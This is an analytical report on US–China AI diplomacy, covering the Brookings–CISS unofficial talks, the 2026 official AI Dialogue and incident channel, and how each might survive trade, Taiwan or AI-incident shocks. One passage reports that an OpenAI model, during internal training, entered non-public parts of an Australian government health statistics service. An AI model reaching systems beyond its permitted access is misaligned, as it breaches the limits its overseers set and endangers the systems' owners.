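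Some series met in China and the United States rather than in a third country. The digital economy group met in Suzhou, China, less than four weeks after Woodside, and in Washington in October 2024. It met again in October 2025, keeping its yearly schedule despite that spring's tariffs. Former officials and experts held a broader security dialogue in the Chinese province of Guizhou from 20 to 22 October 2025, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *NCUSCR Conducts U.S.-China Strategic Security Dialogue and Meetings with Senior Chinese Officials*. Beijing had widened its rare-earth controls eleven days before the dialogue began.

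The US and Chinese governments held one official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and then went more than two years without another, as Xiao Qian, CISS's deputy director, pointed out in September 2026. But the Brookings–CISS group met five times in that period. These dates all come from the organisers, who publicise the meetings they hold but seldom the ones they cancel.

### Why a suspension passes them by

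Beijing's eight countermeasures of August 2022 covered only work between government bodies. Halting Track II talks would have put little pressure on Washington, since no American agency depended on them. Chinese officials would also have lost an easy way to hear what former American officials were thinking.

Track II talks also spare both governments the embarrassment of a public meeting. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments have "total deniability" over the results. They can adopt an idea or ignore it without rejecting it. Meserole said the group worked privately in its early years, which took pressure off the conversations. Side talks and dinners built personal relationships that helped when the pandemic forced the meetings online.

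Participants also think the subject is too important to drop. Edelman said the dialogue rested on mutual interest rather than trust. Xiao said on the 2025 panel that scholars should do preparatory work even when governments were not ready to discuss AI directly. She was encouraged that the five main nuclear powers had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussion.

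### How a freeze still reaches them

Chinese scholars at state universities usually need their university's permission to travel abroad for an unofficial dialogue, and serving military academics are under tighter control. Zhu Qichao, a project lead on the Chinese side, works at the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the People's Liberation Army. Beijing could therefore shrink a delegation without any announcement by leaving travel requests unanswered. Washington could similarly limit attendance at a meeting in the United States by delaying visas. Meeting in a third country avoids the need for a visa from the rival government, but Chinese scholars would still need their employers' permission.

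There appear to be no reports of refused visas or blocked trips for these meetings, and attendance held up. Nearly 40 people came to Munich in February 2025, more than 30 to Dubai and more than 40 to Munich in February 2026. Since 2020, every Brookings–CISS meeting known to have been held in person has taken place in a third country, whether US–China relations were good or bad, so the choice of location probably reflects the group's military subject more than any particular dispute.

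Sanctions affect the talks more visibly. Xiao told the panel that dialogue became harder as sanctions increased. In April 2023, Beijing also sanctioned two private American institutions that had hosted Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen. Neither ran the AI talks, but the sanctions give think tanks that want Chinese partners a reason to be cautious.

Funding is less exposed because the main funders are private, and a suspension cannot cut off their money. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* names the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity. Kahl said the dialogue would not be possible without Minderoo. But a single donor could lose interest, and an institute might decline an invitation that would look bad at home during a crisis.

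### Did unofficial talks prepare the Lima statement?

Participants link their work to the Lima statement of November 2024, in which Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Kahl said the Track II talks had also found agreement on this principle, and that his group was proud the presidents had endorsed it. Andrew Forrest, Minderoo's founder, went further and credited the glossary.

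The order of events fits Kahl's account. Schneider recalled that the group's first attempt at using scenarios included AI and nuclear weapons, and that the participants were ready to discuss them. *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (Breaking Defense, 2023) reported that experts told reporters in November 2023 that the subject could become a point of agreement between the two governments. People such as Fu and Kahl also knew whom to tell in their own capitals.

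Forrest's claim about the glossary is hard to support. The first six terms the two teams discussed in Munich in February 2024 concerned weapons systems, autonomy, lethality and human–machine interaction. CISS's summary of the first nine rounds, published seven months before Lima, does not mention nuclear weapons. The subject may have been too sensitive to include, since Beijing was then avoiding official nuclear talks. But as a result, the only published claims of influence date from after the presidents had agreed.

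Washington was also urging China through official channels to join a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons. Nover's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* recounts that this effort began before the Geneva meeting and that Beijing resisted for months. Track II talks may have made the principle seem worth pursuing by showing American officials that Chinese experts accepted it. Only Chinese officials could say whether the talks helped change Beijing's position. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that the presidents' statement was not a formal agreement.

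Official agreements have also shaped unofficial dialogues. In Dubai in November 2025, the Brookings–CISS group started from the Lima consensus when it discussed AI and nuclear weapons. Beijing had suspended the official nuclear talks sixteen months earlier, so former officials and scholars were discussing part of a subject that the two governments had set aside.

A more recent proposal matches an official text more closely. In an essay collected in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao proposed better communication about major AI incidents and joint discussion of safety testing. She wrote it before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, and the arrangement of that September covered both. The match alone is weak evidence that her essay influenced the arrangement, because incidents involving advanced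 AI systems were becoming more frequent and officials could have thought of a warning line on their own.

### What scholars cannot do

The Brookings–CISS group had held nine rounds of unofficial talks over five years by the time American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, but this did not make the official meeting go well. Ryan Hass of Brookings, who takes part in the dialogue and once handled China at the White House, called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" and blamed poor diplomatic preparation for the two sides' differing expectations. Although scholars can test whether an idea is acceptable, only officials can agree on what their ministers will discuss.

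Participants in unofficial dialogues cannot commit their governments. If a Chinese professor and a former American official agree that no AI system should control a certain weapon, neither military has to change anything. The participants' private status protects the talks during a freeze, but it also lets a government disown whatever they conclude.

The limits of unofficial dialogues matter most in an emergency. If an AI system developed in one country damaged a power grid in the other, the affected government would need to know within hours whether it was an accident. Unofficial participants would probably lack access to the evidence, and the affected government would have no reason to treat a scholar's private assurance as an official statement. The next meeting might also be months away. A trusted contact could still pass on a telephone number or explain how the other side was likely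 to react, but neither would replace an official alert.

Participants may also have little new to say in a crisis, when they are under the most pressure to repeat their government's position. Even on a calm day in January 2025, panelists were silent at first when a journalist asked how the two militaries' approaches to AI compared. Schneider then said that nobody on the panel could speak for either military. She added that Washington had published policies on military AI, while the group was still waiting for comparable statements from the Chinese side.

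The people who know these talks best have not treated them as a substitute for official ones. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai, a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called for reviving the government dialogue on AI, Concordia AI reported. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (September 2026), Xiao called it "remarkable" that two leading AI powers had gone so long without a government dialogue, although her own centre had been meeting Americans throughout.

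## Whether the US–China AI dialogue could survive a similar shock

Official US–China talks on AI restarted in New York on 20 September 2026, four days before Xi's state visit to Washington. They were part of the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the two sides. Xinhua's report that day, which China Daily published as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), contained one sentence on the subject.

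Beijing said in May that the two governments would hold talks on AI, but it was slow to confirm a date. When a reporter asked on 7 September whether a session was a few weeks away, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning replied only that the two sides were in contact about AI, according to Phoenix (2026), a Chinese-language news site.

At the Washington summit, Trump and Xi made the talks a standing arrangement with two parts, the AI Dialogue and the AI incident channel. A crisis could affect them differently, because the channel, like any hotline, matters most during a crisis.

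### Two accounts of the agreement

The White House set out the terms in a fact sheet, quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry published its own summary, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun added to it on 28 September, the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily (2026) reported. The table also includes later remarks by American officials.

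| | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next session | By November 2026 | November 2026 |
| Incidents | A two-way channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for incidents related to AI |
| Testing models before release | Bessent expects the two sides to exchange methods | Not in the public summary |
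| International rules | Talks must not "drift toward global governance" | The United Nations should be the main channel |

The difference in name matters little, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The difference in the last row could cause more trouble. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that Washington rejects "a globalist scheme of control" for AI. If Chinese officials used the Dialogue to promote UN rules, the Americans might be the ones to walk out.

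Neither text defines an incident. Before the summit, Washington had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, but the fact sheet does not include that threshold. The governments have not said publicly who will staff the channel or what either should do after an alert. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent still described the channel as one the two sides had agreed to establish. It may not be working yet, in which case a new dispute could stop officials from finishing it.

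The day after the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. According to VOA, no written statement from the summit records this promise. China's foreign ministry said the two countries should keep AI under human control but did not mention military systems, as the Czech news site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* pointed out.

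Bessent also described the promise more narrowly, saying that AI should not authorise major operations on its own. A commander could meet that standard by approving an operation once and letting the software choose each target. The Lima statement of 2024 covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments published almost the same words. The Shenzhen understanding covers much more, yet Beijing could abandon it without contradicting anything it has published. The understanding would also be hardest to keep in a war over Taiwan. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its opponents, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

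### The chip rule of 16 November

The first test came three days before the Shenzhen summit, with a new US Commerce Department rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to the best AI chips. Existing export controls stop Chinese companies from buying these chips, but the companies could still rent time on them in foreign data centres, train models over the internet and download the results.

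Chinese developers have good reason to look abroad. Between 2022 and June 2026, the United States installed about 72 percent of the world's new AI computing capacity and China 10 percent, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI in Hoje Macau's *IA* (2026). The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence, and Bessent said they were ordering few, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*. About a week after issuing the rule, Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and other Southeast Asian companies, one of them linked to the Chinese technology group Alibaba.

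China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but the summit and the farm talks went ahead. On 1 December the ministry complained about the rule again and accused Washington of trying to suppress Chinese AI, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. It also objected to US Treasury sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets. None of these reported responses threatened the AI Dialogue.

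This record is otherwise reassuring, but the status of the next session is unclear. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026) reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, though it did not attribute the date to any official. By 3 December, neither government appears to have said that the session had taken place or been postponed.

The silence makes it more likely that the session was delayed. Beijing was also vague before the September session, but Xinhua reported that one within hours, and the commerce ministry announced the results of the farm talks. Technical staff could have met on 27 November without publicity, but a meeting between He and Bessent would probably have been reported.

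If the session did slip, the chip rule is only one possible cause. The presidents were due to meet in Miami in mid-December, which gave officials a reason to wait and announce something there. United Daily News reports the agreed deadline as the fourth quarter, so a December session would miss the White House's date but still meet that deadline. If the session had still not taken place by the end of January, the delay would look more like the lapse of 2024.

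### What the trade channel gives and costs

The AI talks now have senior officials in charge, which the 2024 Geneva round lacked. He Lifeng and Scott Bessent can settle disagreements between ministries, and the tariff truce gives them a reason to meet every few months. In September, China's commerce ministry said follow-up work would continue through the same consultations, National Business Daily reported.

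Placing the talks there also changes which disputes endanger them. Beijing has tended to protect economic talks during disputes over Taiwan, so the AI Dialogue is somewhat less vulnerable to those. It is more vulnerable to tariff disputes, which interrupted trade talks in 2018 and 2019.

Those breaks in trade talks lasted weeks or a few months, while the military channels that Beijing closed over Pelosi's visit took more than a year to reopen. On that record, the AI dialogue would be better off tied to trade talks than to military ones.

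One drawback of this arrangement is that the same people handle both AI safety and the disputes that get in its way. Bessent's department imposed the sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups. He Lifeng could ask for looser chip controls in return for cooperation on safety, a bargain that Washington rejected in 2024. If Washington refused again, Beijing would have less reason to attend. Trade officials are also not experts in how AI models fail, so they would need technical staff to help them judge an alert.

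Zhu Guangyao, a former Chinese vice finance minister, expected trade talks to resume in January 2027, when the truce is due to end, and to make progress, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk (2026). If the AI Dialogue meets only alongside those talks, its next session could coincide with the argument over the truce.

### Four possible shocks

The table gives the most likely result of each shock, judged from the earlier cases.

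| Shock | Would probably stop | Would probably continue | Confidence about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington approves the stalled Taiwan arms package | Pentagon visits, perhaps a presidential meeting | Trade talks and the AI Dialogue | Fairly high |
| A senior American visits Taiwan | Military talks and some police work, possibly AI sessions | Trade talks | Low |
| The truce collapses | Trade rounds, and AI sessions with them | Military and drug channels | Fairly high |
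| One side blames the other for an AI incident | Public AI sessions | Private messages between the presidents' aides | Very low |

### If Washington approves the arms package

Beijing would probably sanction American arms companies, hold exercises near Taiwan and refuse to receive Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief. It responded in roughly this way to the record arms sale to Taiwan in December 2025, but left the trade truce in place. It would lose little by shutting out Colby, who already speaks to Chinese officials. The Korea Times reported that he described those conversations in Washington on 1 December and denied that the United States was "pursuing the strangulation of China".

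The nuclear talks of 2024 are the main evidence against this forecast. Like the AI Dialogue, they were new talks on a dangerous technology, and Beijing put them on hold over much smaller arms sales. But China had been avoiding the nuclear talks for months, while it has publicly committed to the AI Dialogue. Guo called the AI Dialogue part of building the "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability" that Xi and Trump have endorsed. Suspending it would mean abandoning part of Xi's policy, so Beijing would need a strong reason.

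The AI Dialogue could still suffer indirectly. Beijing reportedly threatened twice in 2026 to cancel a presidential meeting over the package. The September session took place days before a summit, and without a summit ahead, officials would have less reason to finish work on the incident channel. A missed session is therefore more likely than a declared suspension. The forecast is least reliable if the package is approved in early January, because Beijing could then respond by letting the truce expire.

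### If a senior American visits Taiwan

Beijing suspended cooperation after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan but not after a US cabinet member's visit in 2020, so a suspension is not certain. If Beijing responded as it did in 2022, it would again halt military talks and probably some joint work on drugs and deportations. The 2022 decision is a less clear guide to the AI Dialogue. Beijing suspended work that Washington valued but spared economic talks, and Washington values the AI Dialogue, which is part of the economic talks. He Lifeng could easily keep meeting Bessent on tariffs and drop AI from the agenda.

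China would have reasons to keep the AI dialogue going. Suspending work on AI accidents would expose it to the complaint John Kerry made about climate, that Beijing was punishing the whole world. Chinese officials also want a place to object to chip controls. If the talks did stop, Xi could restore them quickly because he has been meeting Trump every few months. He and Biden restored climate talks after three months. The AI sessions are about as likely to stop as to continue, but there is only one recent case of a broad suspension to judge from.

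In 2023 Beijing refused the American defence secretary's call without announcing that it had closed the line. It would probably treat an AI incident channel the same way, leaving it formally open and deciding case by case whether to answer.

### If the truce collapses

If neither government extends the truce, both can bring back the trade restrictions they suspended. Washington's proposed 20 percent tariff could also double, according to The Business Times.

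The AI Dialogue would probably stop if the next trade round did, but only because the same people run both and the dialogue has no other known place to meet. In 2025 Beijing answered tariffs of more than 100 percent without suspending any non-trade channel, and there is no sign that it would now suspend the AI talks in retaliation. Maritime safety meetings and drug cooperation would probably continue, as they did in 2025.

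The break would probably be short, because both economies suffer when the tariffs return. Both governments also seem to want an extension. When reports of the new American tariffs appeared on 25 November, Guo asked Washington to keep trade relations developing steadily, according to VietnamPlus' *Trung Quốc kêu gọi Mỹ "duy trì sự phát triển ổn định*. Still, analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named the new chip curbs and the unfinished tariff deal as threats to the détente. A longer break would be more likely if the collapse began with chips, because the two governments would then be quarrelling over AI itself.

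### If one side blames the other for an AI incident

If a model developed in China disrupted an American port's scheduling system, American investigators would have to work out whether a test had gone wrong, a criminal had used the model, or the Chinese government had ordered an attack. Washington could ask through the incident channel, but Bessent described it as a way for each government to warn the other about its own models, and in this case Beijing might know less than Washington. The Chinese official who answered would need permission from superiors to say anything, and a denial would be the safest reply.

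OpenAI said that in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. It reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual records. Australia is an American ally and could take that explanation on trust. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's system, Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe an American company. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria and a common idea of how to respond, one government could mistake a technical event for an attack.

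The closest precedent is the 2023 Chinese balloon incident, when Washington postponed a visit to Beijing only after the public learned of the balloon. After an AI incident, the two governments would probably also exchange messages quietly at first, then cancel a session once the news came out. The balloon did little damage, so a harmful AI incident could lead to a longer break. If the accused government admitted a mistake within hours, though, the two sides might keep talking. This forecast is the least reliable because nobody has yet seen how either government would respond to such an incident, even though they created the channel to deal with one.

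### Making the channel sturdier

One option is to separate the incident channel from the political talks and staff it around the clock with specialists. A specialist could quickly say whether a model was under test, while a vice premier would first need a briefing. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, suggested starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive. These exchanges would also give the people at each end some practice working together.

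Separation alone would not protect such a line. Beijing cancelled the maritime safety meetings in 2022 although they were technical, and it ignored an American admiral's request to speak to Chinese theatre commanders. Letting duty officers acknowledge an alert without asking their superiors would matter more. Regular test messages would also help, because if one side stopped answering, the other would find out before an emergency.

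A standing calendar with fixed dates, like that of the maritime safety group, protects well against the kind of lapse that ended the 2024 AI talks, but poorly against a deliberate suspension. The maritime group probably lost two rounds to such a suspension after Pelosi's visit. A calendar for AI would work better if its dates did not depend on the trade truce. The September 2026 agreement named a month for a session, which may already have been delayed.

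The presidents could promise in writing to keep the incident channel open whatever else happened. A government that broke the promise would at least have to explain itself. But the presidents had agreed in Bali to maintain contact at all levels, and less than three months later Beijing refused a call from the US defence secretary.

The two sides could more easily keep a narrower promise, such as acknowledging any alert within two hours without having to explain or discuss it. Beijing could do that even while refusing political contact, and Washington would know that its warning had arrived. Washington may be as reluctant as Beijing to make such a promise. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and his administration might see even a modest written duty as a first step towards it.

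In July 2026, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China promotes, at a conference in Shanghai. A multilateral body might keep working during a bilateral dispute, as China stayed in the UN climate process in 2022 while it suspended talks with Washington. It could maintain agreed definitions of an incident, or pass messages between the two governments if one refused the other's calls.

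Washington is unlikely to trust a body that Beijing sponsors, and it has asked the G20 not to govern AI. A neutral country where both governments already meet might be a more acceptable relay. But any relay adds delay, and few governments would send details of a failure in their own advanced models through a third party. A multilateral body is therefore better suited to preparation than to the first hours of an emergency.

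All four options deal with what happens after something has gone wrong. In an opinion article for the Chinese magazine Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) argued that the Dialogue should next address what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Fewer incidents would mean fewer occasions when someone has to answer. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods is a start, but Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.
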